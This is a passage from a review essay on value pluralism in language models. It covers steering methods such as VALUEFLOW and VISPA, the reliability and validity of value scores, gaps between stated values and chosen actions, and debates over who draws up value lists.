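Gemma 3 was both the judge and one of the models under test, so it may have favoured its own way of expressing a value. Kim and colleagues chose it because its rankings were less biased than other candidates', and they checked the scoring with 25 human evaluators. The evaluators' judgements of which text was stronger matched the database's rankings in 85.3% of comparisons. Their placements of answers among reference texts differed from the judge's by about 0.4 positions on average.

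Steering toward several values at once was less successful. Models combined similar values roughly as requested, but opposed values interfered with each other. When models were prompted to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one typically fell sharply while the other changed little or rose slightly. In tests with five values, the one with the strongest positive target dominated the answer, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. The definition requires a model to hit every target, so these models met it far better for single values than for conflicting ones, which are the cases that matter most to a pluralist.

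In a final test, Kim and colleagues examined whether value profiles help a model predict the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. They built each profile from 5% of the survey data and compared it with a prompt that only named the group. Average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Phi-4's accuracy on religious groups rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, but across the three models the profiles lowered accuracy in 7 of 24 comparisons. The task was to predict each group's most common answer, so even perfect predictions would leave out members who gave other answers.

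### How VISPA selects values and activates them

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) pursued all three targets by changing a model's internal activations instead of its instructions. Its pool has 31 entries: Schwartz's ten values, six cultural dimensions such as individualism, seven moral theories, four concepts from AI safety, and four ideas from outside Western moral traditions (face, karma, honour and spirituality). The mixture is strange because it includes utilitarianism, which is a theory about all values, and "toxicity", which is a fault. The system works in three steps.

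1. A classifier scores how relevant each of the 31 entries is to the prompt and keeps the top six.
2. A small Llama model writes a short comment under the influence of each selected entry.
3. A second model, the backbone, uses the comments to produce the final output.

For the second step, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of texts that describe the same scene but take opposite attitudes to a value. As in Yu and colleagues' work on the moral foundations, the pairs give a direction for each value, which the system adds to the model's activations as the model writes.

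In the third step, the backbone summarises all six comments to cover the range of views, uses the best-fitting comment to represent a chosen perspective, or combines the answers the comments imply to match a population.

Most of the tests used VITAL, a collection of health questions. The baselines were the unsteered backbone, two systems that draw on a group of specialised models, and Ethos, which prompts one model to play several roles. An automatic check measured the range of views in an answer as the share of relevant values it covered. With Llama 2 7B as the backbone, VISPA covered 35.9%, Ethos 23.1% and the unsteered model 20.8%. VISPA came first on five of the seven backbones, and Ethos on the two Qwen models.

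VISPA's results for a chosen perspective were weaker. In 6 of the 14 comparisons that Zheng and colleagues report, the unsteered model beat both versions of VISPA. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B scored 67.7% unsteered and at most 52.6% with VISPA. Those questions ask whether a given value supports or opposes an action, and a model can answer them by understanding the value, without being steered toward it.

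VISPA did better at matching populations. With every backbone, it came closest or tied for closest to the human distribution on a set of moral choices. The backbones were all older models, such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their selected values with Schwartz's ten values, used as a fixed set. The averages over the six backbone models they tested are as follows.

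| Target | Schwartz's ten | Six selected from 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of views (coverage) | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| Chosen perspective (accuracy) | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Population (distance, lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.222 |

Selection clearly helped match populations but made almost no difference to coverage, and on two backbones the fixed ten covered more. The coverage result is a good one for short fixed lists. One reason for it may be that the classifier rarely chose the entries meant to broaden the pool. In the coverage tests, "harmfulness" was among the top six for 66% of prompts, while "face" and the southern African ethic of ubuntu each appeared for less than 1%.

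VISPA and VALUEFLOW reach different but compatible conclusions about the usefulness of steering through activations. Kim and colleagues also tried this method and found that it gave only limited control. VALUEFLOW requires each answer to reach a particular intensity, whereas VISPA requires comments that differ from one another.

### What happens to the other values

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) focuses on how steering affects values that nobody had targeted, which neither earlier project mainly set out to measure. Chen and Shen generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's survey, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. Four models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after steering. The researchers converted the judgements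 into scores for the ten basic values.

The gain is the change in the target value's average score. The tax measures how closely the values move together. For every pair of values *u* and *w*, Chen and Shen calculated the correlation R between their changes across the test items, and then combined the results:

nVAT = √(Σ R²ᵤw) / √10

If steering changed each value independently, the correlations and the tax would be close to zero. A high tax means that a developer who changes one value should expect others to change too.

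When the prompt included examples of the desired behaviour, gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. On hedonism, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini gained only 0.06, yet both had a tax of 0.13. Gain alone is therefore a poor guide to side effects, as Chen and Shen argue.

But these taxes are small. The reported figures must exclude each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, because including it would make the formula give at least 1. A tax of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two different values. A test with a neutral prompt would help show how much of that correlation is ordinary variation in a model's answers.

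Fine-tuning sometimes failed to strengthen the value it targeted. Chen and Shen trained Qwen3 4B to reinforce security using two standard methods, and its average security score fell by 0.118 with one and 0.148 with the other.

One of Chen and Shen's examples shows a side effect of steering a model to suppress power. Before steering, the model offered to guide families at a crowded health fair to the right services and watch their children. After steering, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage. Suppressing power also reduced the model's benevolence, apparently because it had treated helping people as a way of directing them. Chen and Shen picked this example because the change was large, so it is not typical.

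They also claim that the tax "recovers" Schwartz's circle. Conformity, tradition and security often had the strongest links to other values, and these three are neighbours on the circle. However, three values drawn at random from the ten would be neighbours about one time in 12. Schwartz's theory also predicts that neighbours rise and fall together and that opposites move in opposite directions, but the total strength of a value's links doesn't show which values it is linked to.

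The evidence on that question is mixed. Chen and Shen report that strong links often joined distant parts of the circle. This would fit the theory if those links were negative, but they found both positive and negative links and do not show that the sign depends on distance. VALUEFLOW offers better evidence for the circle, because similar values combined and opposed values competed, although this result comes from only five pairs of values per list. In the study of 106 models, by contrast, prompting a change in one value left the others almost unchanged.

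The word "tax" also implies that values should move separately. Schwartz would expect a model's concern for humanity and its kindness to users to rise together, and most users would be pleased if they did. Chen and Shen say their measure doesn't indicate whether a shift is good or bad, so a developer has to look at the individual changes before treating a high score as a problem.

### Different answers or different views

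Steering can produce answers that give different reasons for the same conclusion, so a user who wants the range of reasonable views may see only one. Zheng and colleagues give six comments on wearing a mask to protect others from a virus, each based on one value: security, benevolence, commonsense morality, achievement, conformity or universalism. All six support wearing a mask. The achievement comment says that illness disrupts work, and the conformity comment says that shared rules help public places run smoothly. None mentions personal freedom, the objection most often raised in public debate, although self-direction and individualism were both in the pool of values.

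Agreement among the conclusions isn't always a failure. In another of their examples, a vet can discuss humane options with the owner of a dying animal or let the animal suffer, and all six comments favor the discussion. Hardly anyone would defend the alternative. Different reasons for the same conclusion can also matter, because they may lead to different conduct later. A person who wears a mask out of conformity will probably stop when the rule ends, while someone who wears it out of benevolence may keep it on when visiting a hospital.

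The comments sometimes conflict. On eating a mango with dirty hands, the harmfulness comment recommends washing them first, and the hedonism comment recommends enjoying the fruit at once. The two answers about the start-up also give opposite advice. But only one answer represents each value. Two people who both put security first could disagree about the start-up, because one trusts a permanent contract and the other thinks new skills protect better against unemployment. A model steered toward security gives whichever of these arguments it associates with the word "security".

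The coverage scores cannot show how often this happens, because they count the values an answer expresses, not the positions it defends. Zheng and colleagues also asked two judges which of two answers was more pluralistic, and the judges chose VISPA's answers more often than the baselines'. However, both judges were among the paper's authors, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

Developers have a different argument for using named values, which is that people can inspect them. Zheng and colleagues say that stating values explicitly makes it clearer how ethical considerations affect an answer. Kim and colleagues kept familiar value names in their database, although some overlap, so that people could interpret and control the results. The roadmap makes a similar case for pluralistic methods in general. With ordinary preference training, a developer may not know why a model favours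 caution over freedom. If the values are named, an auditor can see that the system selected security, remove that value or lower its target, and compare the new answer with the original.

This is an advantage even if the list is imperfect. But the record shows only what the developer asked for. In VISPA, the backbone rewrites the comments and can drop a consideration or add one of its own. A label can also mislead. The "toxicity" comment about the mango contains exaggerated praise for the decision to eat it, which few people would expect from the name. An auditor therefore needs to read the answers as well as the list of values.

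## Whether the scores are stable and predict behaviour

A record of a model's values is useful to an auditor if it indicates how the model will answer other questions. The scores can do this only if they stay about the same when someone repeats the test in a slightly different form, and if they match the model's behaviour.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the consistency of a test's results, such as between repeated sittings, versions of the test, or raters. A reliable test can still lack construct validity, which means it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. For example, shoe size can be measured reliably but is not a valid measure of honesty.

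Psychologists assume that a person's basic values are fairly stable, so they usually attribute inconsistent answers to the questionnaire. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review of psychological tests on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's own answers may be unstable too. They also compare giving a human test to a model with using a test in another culture without checking that its concepts mean the same there. A questionnaire is valid for people because their answers group together as the theory predicts and are related to what they do. Researchers have to show that both are true of models too.

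The review gives several reasons to doubt that the scores are stable and predict behaviour. Some models agree with both a statement and its reverse, which suggests that they tend to agree whatever the statement says. Some favour whichever option is labelled "A". When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this preference, the models' answers to political questions looked random. Models may also have seen the questionnaires in training. They avoid endorsing less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but express them when asked indirectly. Their ratings of themselves do not fit Schwartz's circular model of values, and their free-text answers fit it better but not fully.

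Findings on reliability are mixed, so a good result for one test is little reason to trust another. In multiple-choice personality tests, a model's answers to items about the same trait often agree closely, but its scores can change when researchers reword the test. Larger models tend to be more reliable in personality tests that involve role play. On questions about values, however, base models have been more consistent than models with further training.

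Evidence about a model's values comes in three main forms, which differ in how close they are to ordinary use:

- **Self-report:** the model rates how important honesty is on a questionnaire.
- **Choice in a scenario:** the model chooses between telling a friend that her speech was dull and praising it.
- **Labelled free text:** the model writes advice for the friend, and a person or another model labels the values in it.

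Self-report is the easiest to score. Free text is closest to what users see, but labelling it adds another source of error. Ye and colleagues report that the values models show in forced choices often differ from those they express in conversation.

### Wording and response format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how far trivial changes to a survey alter a model's answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Every model's answers changed significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. The order of the options could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model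 resembles one country more than another.

In a less direct test, models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had a large effect on preferences about long-term orientation (0.770) and almost no effect on preferences about power distance, or acceptance of hierarchy (0.015). Telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed some ratings. Khan and colleagues regard the choice of role as trivial, but a manager and a coach could reasonably look for different things in a letter.

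The effect sizes are hard to interpret because the formula in the paper multiplies each group's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. With two groups of equal size, the result is half the actual difference. This doesn't undermine the significance tests, which used the same formula on shuffled data.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original evidence came from forced choices between two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries, but a ranking of countries appeared when they removed it. A forced choice can make a weak habit look like a value, just as someone indifferent between two identical coins may still pick the left one more often when told to choose. But "no preference" is also the socially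 acceptable answer, and choosing it does not guarantee that the model would treat people equally when it had to choose.

### Scores under a persona

Some changes to a prompt, such as assigning a persona, are supposed to change the answer. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, told 15 models to play each of 100 characters while answering the original 30-item moral foundations questionnaire. They asked each question ten times per character, a total of 30,000 questions per model. This let them separate a model's variation within one persona from its variation between personas.

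Variation within a persona is the standard deviation of its ten ratings on a question, averaged over all personas and questions. Robustness is 1 divided by this average. Susceptibility is the variation between personas, calculated as the standard deviation of the 100 personas' mean ratings on a question, averaged over the questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a robustness of about 108, so its ratings within a persona typically varied by less than 0.01 points on the scale from 0 to 5. The least robust models, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Grok 4, scored about 3.3, or a variation of about 0.3 points. Susceptibility differed much less between models, from about 0.66 to 1.04 points, so even in the least robust models, changing the persona affected ratings more than repeating the question did.

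High robustness is weaker evidence of stable values than it sounds, because Costa and colleagues' measure tests whether a model repeats itself when given the same prompt, not whether it would give the same answer to a reworded question. They also used a low temperature, which reduces the randomness in a model's output. At a temperature of zero, every model would be perfectly robust by their definition. They attribute robustness to training after pre-training, because a model's family accounts for about 96% of the differences in robustness on a logarithmic scale, but models in one family often have similar pre-training as well.

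A model's value scores can change with the persona it is given. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that gave the same answers when playing a monk and when playing a nightclub owner would be bad at role play. But it means the scores describe a model together with its instructions. A company that tells a model to act as a debt collector can't assume that the scores from a test without a persona still apply.

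### Ranking statements against one another

A model can rate every value as important without showing how it prioritises them. To avoid this, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which respondents arrange statements in order of priority. The team, which is not the one that developed VISPA, wrote 140 moral statements, using Schwartz's refined values as the main framework. Then 35 people from 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4. Each column had a fixed number of places, from eight at each end to 28 in the middle.

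Twelve models each ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two temperatures. A program converted the rankings into columns, which produced 240 sorts.

Ranking adds information about priorities that single ratings can leave out. Like centring, it removes the effect of a general habit of giving high ratings, but it can't show whether a respondent cares about all 140 statements or none. It also forces respondents to choose between statements that seem equally important to them.

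The models differed greatly in how consistently they ranked the statements. At a temperature of zero, the correlation between repeated sorts averaged 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.473 for GPT-5.1. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B gave identical rankings every time, even at the higher temperature. Zheng and colleagues rightly distinguish consistency from validity, since a model that returned the statements in the order it received them would also be perfectly consistent.

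The study's main measure of similarity to people has a serious weakness. It based the human structure on three viewpoints on which participants differed, but based each model's structure on differences between that model's own repeated runs. For a model that always gave nearly the same ranking, the measure therefore compared little except noise, and for the two small Qwen models it was undefined. Low scores for very consistent models don't show that their priorities differ from people's.

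A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. The median correlation was only 0.143, and the highest was 0.332. Either the models' priorities were unlike those of these 35 people, or ranking 140 statements in one answer was too difficult to reveal the models' priorities. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that the rankings predict behaviour.

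### Stated values and chosen actions

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues compared models' answers to the moral foundations questionnaire with the models' judgements on vignettes. They found gaps between the models' abstract principles and concrete judgements, which they called "moral hypocrisy", as Yu and colleagues note.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for a similar gap with Schwartz's 56 specific values. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 scenarios. In one task, a model rated its agreement with a value in a scenario. In the other, it chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. They ran each task with eight versions of the prompt and averaged the answers.

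For the seven models in the paper's results, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in between 14% and 19% of 7,392 pairs. The paper puts more emphasis on the F1 score, which ranged from 0.179 to 0.564 and makes the gap look larger because it ignores every pair in which the model endorsed the value both times. Suppose a model endorses the value in both tasks in 80 of 100 pairs, rejects it in both in 5, and is inconsistent in 15. Its answers match in 85% of pairs, but its F1 score is only 10 / (10 + 15), or 0.4.

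Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would give an F1 score of about 0.3, so most of the models did better than chance. Most also had fewer mismatches than chance would produce. If a model rejected a quarter of the values at random in each task, its answers would disagree in about 38% of pairs. So a model's stated values help predict its choices in this test, though with many exceptions.

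In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing the action against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. A single correction for "hypocrisy" would therefore not work for both models.

Some mismatches may come from how the test describes the actions. In one example, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group openly rather than show "unwavering support for them in every instance". Many loyal people would do the same. In another, a model rejected social power but chose to delegate tasks and hold its team to deadlines, which is ordinary management. Human annotators judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions correct, so faulty items could explain a noticeable part of a gap this small. The test also has no human comparison group,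 although psychologists have long documented such gaps in people.

The "actions" are also only sentences the model selects. A closer test of prediction would use answers a model gives in its normal work. Ye and colleagues report that value scores from free text have predicted how models do on safety tests, which is encouraging, although Ye also led the development of the tool used to get that result. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that prompts chosen to bring out certain moral foundations could change a model's behaviour on other tasks. This is consistent with a link between scores and behaviour, but the prompt may have influenced each separately.

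### Two annotators and the same texts

Free text avoids some problems of self-report, but the results then depend on the labeller. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) collected 588 morals that people in 14 language groups wrote for 14 stories, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote. The same two models then labelled every moral with any of Schwartz's ten values it expressed.

| Morals with none of the ten values | GPT-4o as annotator | Gemini as annotator |
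|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Written by models | 2.6% | 0.1% |

A researcher using GPT-4o's labels would conclude that Schwartz's list misses over a third of the lessons people take from stories, but with Gemini's labels the list would seem to cover nearly all of them. Yet the annotators agreed on 85.3% of the yes-or-no labels, and their rankings of the values by frequency had a correlation of 0.867. Wu and Piper suggest that Gemini applied a lower threshold for marking a value as present.

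If this is right, comparisons are safer when both annotators support them. Both found values in the models' morals more often than in people's, and both found that models relied more heavily on common values such as security and benevolence. But comparing percentages from studies that used different annotators would be a mistake.

Even a label that correctly identifies what an answer is about may not show who would agree with the answer. Ye and colleagues describe an answer saying that wealthy people are not necessarily greedy and may care about the greater good. Annotators labelled it as expressing power because of its theme, but those who felt it matched their own views tended to value conformity.

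### Noise and justified change

A good instrument can give different scores in different situations. For example, a friend with a job interview tomorrow may need frank criticism, while a dying friend may need comfort. Suppose two models rate the importance of honesty from 1 to 5 in both situations, each described in two wordings.

| Situation | Model A, wording 1 | Model A, wording 2 | Model B, wording 1 | Model B, wording 2 |
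|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview tomorrow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Friend is dying | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Both models have an average of 3.5 and the same spread of scores, but Model A's scores change with the friend's situation, while Model B's change only with the wording. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to vary wording and situation independently and repeat each combination. The researcher also has to state in advance which changes ought to matter, which requires a moral judgement that no statistical method can supply.

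Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine recent models with a design of this kind. In one of their three scenarios, a model working in technical support has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and set the stakes at five levels, which in this scenario ranged from a small extra fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In other versions, they added a fact that settled the matter, such as a request for the upgrade from the person responsible for the customer.

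Paraphrasing alone changed the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points at one level of stakes in one scenario. Eight of the nine models varied by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Libert and colleagues intended the paraphrases to keep every morally relevant feature, but rewriting a scenario can accidentally make a danger sound more urgent. It would help if independent readers checked the paraphrases before the models were tested.

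Changing the stakes produced more orderly results. When Libert and colleagues averaged over the paraphrases, most models either kept the same choice as the stakes rose or moved steadily in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, a sensible response to price.

A model can also be too stable, and a test that rewards only consistency would count this as a success. In a scenario about a financial company's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently preferred to tell the customer the details, even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

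### Whether averaging recovers a stable profile

Defenders of value scores can reply that single answers are always noisy, and that researchers should average over many contexts. Psychologists average people's answers too, which is why a questionnaire has several items for each value. Ye and colleagues note that many researchers treat a model as a population of possible answers and look for the pattern across them.

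The reply is right that averaging reduces errors that are independent of one another. If answers vary between wordings with a standard deviation of σ, the error in an average over *n* wordings is about σ/√n. Libert and colleagues found an orderly response to stakes after averaging, which is evidence that this can work. But when some paraphrases almost always lead a model to act and others almost never do, σ can be close to 50 percentage points. An average over five wordings then has an error of about 22 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 100 wordings.

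Researchers also have to average over different wordings of the prompt. In a small check on GPT-5.1 alone, Zheng and colleagues paraphrased their instructions, ran the original and the paraphrase three times each, and compared the average rankings. If the wording made no difference, the two averages should have correlated at about 0.74, given how closely the model's repeated runs agreed. They correlated at 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. More runs of a single prompt would have given a more precise profile for that prompt, but not for the model in general.

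Averaging over prompts cannot remove an error that occurs with all of them, such as a tendency to give respectable answers. It also doesn't ensure that stated values match chosen actions. Shen and colleagues averaged over eight prompts in both of their tasks and still found differences between the two.

Averaging over situations, unlike averaging over wordings, can remove information that a user needs. The average of 96% and 2% is 49%, which does not describe Claude Sonnet 4.6's advice on either the cheapest or the most expensive upgrade. To predict behaviour, researchers should average over wordings within each situation and report the situations separately.

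Libert and colleagues leave open whether models have an underlying policy that wording obscures, or whether sensitivity to wording is part of how they decide. Averaging across wordings would recover something that guides the model's answers only in the first case. Researchers could investigate this by calculating a profile from half of a large set of wordings and situations and using it to predict the model's free-text answers in the other half. If the profile predicted those answers no better than the average profile of all models did, it would be of little use to an auditor, even if it was stable.

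## Whether a list can be complete, and who draws it up

A value profile covers only the values on the list it was built from, even if it predicts a model's answers well. Someone chose those values, and anything else people care about is not scored. Critics of fixed lists therefore ask whether any list could include everything that matters, and who has the authority to decide what goes on it.

### Lists that pluralist philosophers have written

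Several pluralists have written their own lists. John Finnis, a legal philosopher, named seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He holds that each is good in itself and that none reduces to another. Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, which are things a just society should enable everyone to do or be, such as staying healthy, forming attachments and playing. In her view, a government can't make up for a shortfall in one by supplying more of another.

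Finnis and Nussbaum both expect some disagreement about the details. Finnis attaches no importance to having exactly seven goods on his list, but he thinks any further good will turn out to be a way of pursuing one or more of the seven. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and lets each society specify the items differently. She thinks, for example, that Germany may have good reason to ban some antisemitic speech that the United States protects. The economist Amartya Sen, who originated the capability approach, accepted that people need lists for particular purposes but declined to endorse one list for all purposes. He objected to theorists choosing a list for everybody without public discussion.

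The broader Finnis's headings are, the easier it is to defend his claim that the list is complete. If someone proposes humour as an eighth good, he can file it under play or friendship. Schwartz's list is similarly hard to refute because "benevolence" can include honesty, loyalty and forgiveness. Broad headings let a list cover more values but blur the differences between them, so whether a list is complete enough depends on which distinctions its users need.

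A philosopher can revise a list of values in a sentence, but researchers who want to separate honesty from benevolence in a labelled dataset may have to relabel thousands of answers and retrain any model that predicts the labels. The new scores then won't be comparable with the old ones. Psychologists do revise their lists, as Atari and colleagues did when they split fairness in two, but older datasets keep the single label. Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by storing finer labels. Yao and colleagues labelled 58 specific items before combining them into ten values, so anyone who has the item labels can separate honesty from benevolence without relabelling anything.

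### Alignment research without a definition of values

Fixed lists look better when compared with what many researchers use instead. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They report that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences in place of values, and 91% do not say which people's values the system should follow. A preference here is usually a rater's choice between two model answers.

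Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two annotators, both co-authors of the review, read each remaining paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as measurable.

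The annotators often disagreed. Smart and colleagues put the annotators' average agreement at about 85%, but the 15 rows in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, the annotators agreed 75.1% of the time. Two people who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 for this question. The annotators agreed less often on whether a paper is monist or pluralist (54.0%) and on whether it treats values as static or dynamic (51.0%).

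The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. But the sampling method probably inflated it, because three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and researchers who cite them are especially likely to work with preferences. The sample also ends in 2024, so it predates several of the projects that steer models with lists of values.

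Even so, the review supports a modest argument for lists. Suppose most raters prefer an answer that praises a friend's dull wedding speech. A preference dataset records that this answer won, but not whether the raters cared about the friend's feelings, disliked the tone of the other answer or just liked the shorter text. A researcher who labels the winning answer +1 for benevolence makes a claim that others can dispute, for instance by pointing out that honesty falls under benevolence too.

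Smart and colleagues want alignment researchers to learn from anthropology, which studies how values get their meaning within a particular society. They don't themselves recommend lists, and they class even Schwartz's theory as monistic.

A model that advises people about their jobs and friendships favours some values over others, whether or not its developers have named them. Some researchers still think they can postpone questions about values. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, who assume that nobody has to solve the philosophy of value before making a very capable model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. That may be right about catastrophes, but it doesn't address the values a model favours in everyday advice.

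### The choices behind a list

*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates two levels of choice. First-order choices determine which values a system uses and how it measures them, and second-order choices determine who may make those choices and by what process. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, an abstract on the same framework, names five dimensions. Yao and colleagues' dataset, Value FULCRA, involves a choice on each.

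| Dimension | Question | Choice in Value FULCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as a value? | Schwartz's ten values |
| Origin | Whose values are they? | Experts, a national survey or a user could supply the target |
| Measurement | How do researchers record them? | As −1, 0 or +1 for each value in each answer |
| Aggregation | How do separate judgements combine? | By majority vote over five prompts |
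| Legitimacy | Who may decide all this, and how? | The researchers decided |

The first four are first-order choices, and the last is second-order. In a 2024 talk, also titled *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh says that developers base first-order choices on implicit assumptions about what is legitimate and give little justification for preferring one approach to another. She still sees a use for lists, and suggests that Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory could give developers a better-grounded set of values than asking people what they prefer.

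Kasirzadeh warns against "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides a monistic system. For example, a developer could advertise separate controls for ten values but train the model on a single approval score that does not reflect them. She proposes "value cards", based on the parts of her framework, to make such gaps easier to see. A card for Value FULCRA might look much like the table above. A critic could then object to one choice, such as the majority vote, without rejecting the rest.

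Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that treating pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralist principles. The first claim is plausible, since a medical assistant and a debating tool may need different methods. The second is less convincing, because value pluralism is a claim about values, and a person can consistently think it is true everywhere and still disagree with others about how to build a model.

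*LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) draws a related distinction between procedural pluralism, which concerns how developers build a model, and behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values the model expresses in use. A model can have either without the other. The team that built VISPA chose a pool of 31 values and used it to make a model's answers more varied, which is behavioural pluralism under the team's own control. Conversely, a citizens' assembly with members of many faiths and parties could decide that a model should always give the same warning about mixing two medicines.

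Engelmann and Movva ask researchers to say why pluralism matters for each application. People who use a medical tool may want a say in how it works without wanting it to offer a range of opinions on dosage. For questions about assisted dying, they may want both a say and a range of opinions.

### When a category flattens what it describes

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a system can produce varied answers and still impose one set of categories on everybody. Mushkani calls this failure "ontological flattening" and gives four conditions for diagnosing it:

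1. The original concept is contested, or depends on its situation or history.
2. The system turns it into a restricted category, measurement or target.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears or becomes unavailable to later users.
4. The people affected have no real standing to challenge or revise the category.

In Yao and colleagues' labelling prompt, a parent wants to track their daughter's phone. The first condition holds because families disagree about when watching a child is care and when it is control. The second holds because each answer receives one of three labels under each of ten headings. The third holds if researchers keep only the majority label, since three votes for −1 and two for +1 produce the same label as five votes for −1.

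The fourth condition holds if the daughter has no way to ask for a separate heading for privacy. A user who fills in a questionnaire to set the target can change the scores under the ten headings, but not the headings themselves.

Mushkani accepts that computers need categories, and considers it acceptable to compress values into them if the system's scope is limited, its designers document their reasons and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or ask for revisions. A Schwartz label set in a paper that compares two models might meet this standard if the researchers published every vote. The same set would be harder to justify as an undisclosed training target for a product with millions of users.

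The first condition does little to identify bad categories, because almost any moral concept is contested somewhere. The third and fourth help most, and researchers could address both while keeping the list. They could publish the minority labels and invite people to propose new headings. But a list that changes after every objection can't be used to compare this year's model with last year's, so someone still has to decide which objections justify a change.

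A list drawn up with public participation still has to be shortened. In one of Mushkani's illustrative cases, a project on images of public spaces, participants from 30 community organisations proposed 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers turned these into training targets by majority vote.

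Raters preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but neutral judgements remained common. Mushkani notes that a neutral judgement can mean that the image shows too little, that two considerations balance, or that people disagree. A dataset that allows only wins and losses treats all three as missing preferences. Although the communities in this case helped write the list, much of what they said was lost at a later step.

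### Values named from conversations

Researchers can also draw up a list after examining what models do. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required interpretation more than facts.

They then prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in each conversation, defining a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response. For example, if a user complains that her job doesn't suit her and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the short label might be "personal agency". If Claude suggests using the job to learn new skills, it might be "professional growth".

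This produced 3,307 distinct values. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 266 groups, then 26, then five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%).

Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all value occurrences in the model's answers. Huang and colleagues found few such values in the human lists they examined, which have no obvious place for "logical coherence". They did match each of Schwartz's values to something in their own taxonomy, pairing stimulation, for instance, with groups such as "playfulness and humor". So a borrowed list may identify real features of a model's answers but miss many of the most frequent ones.

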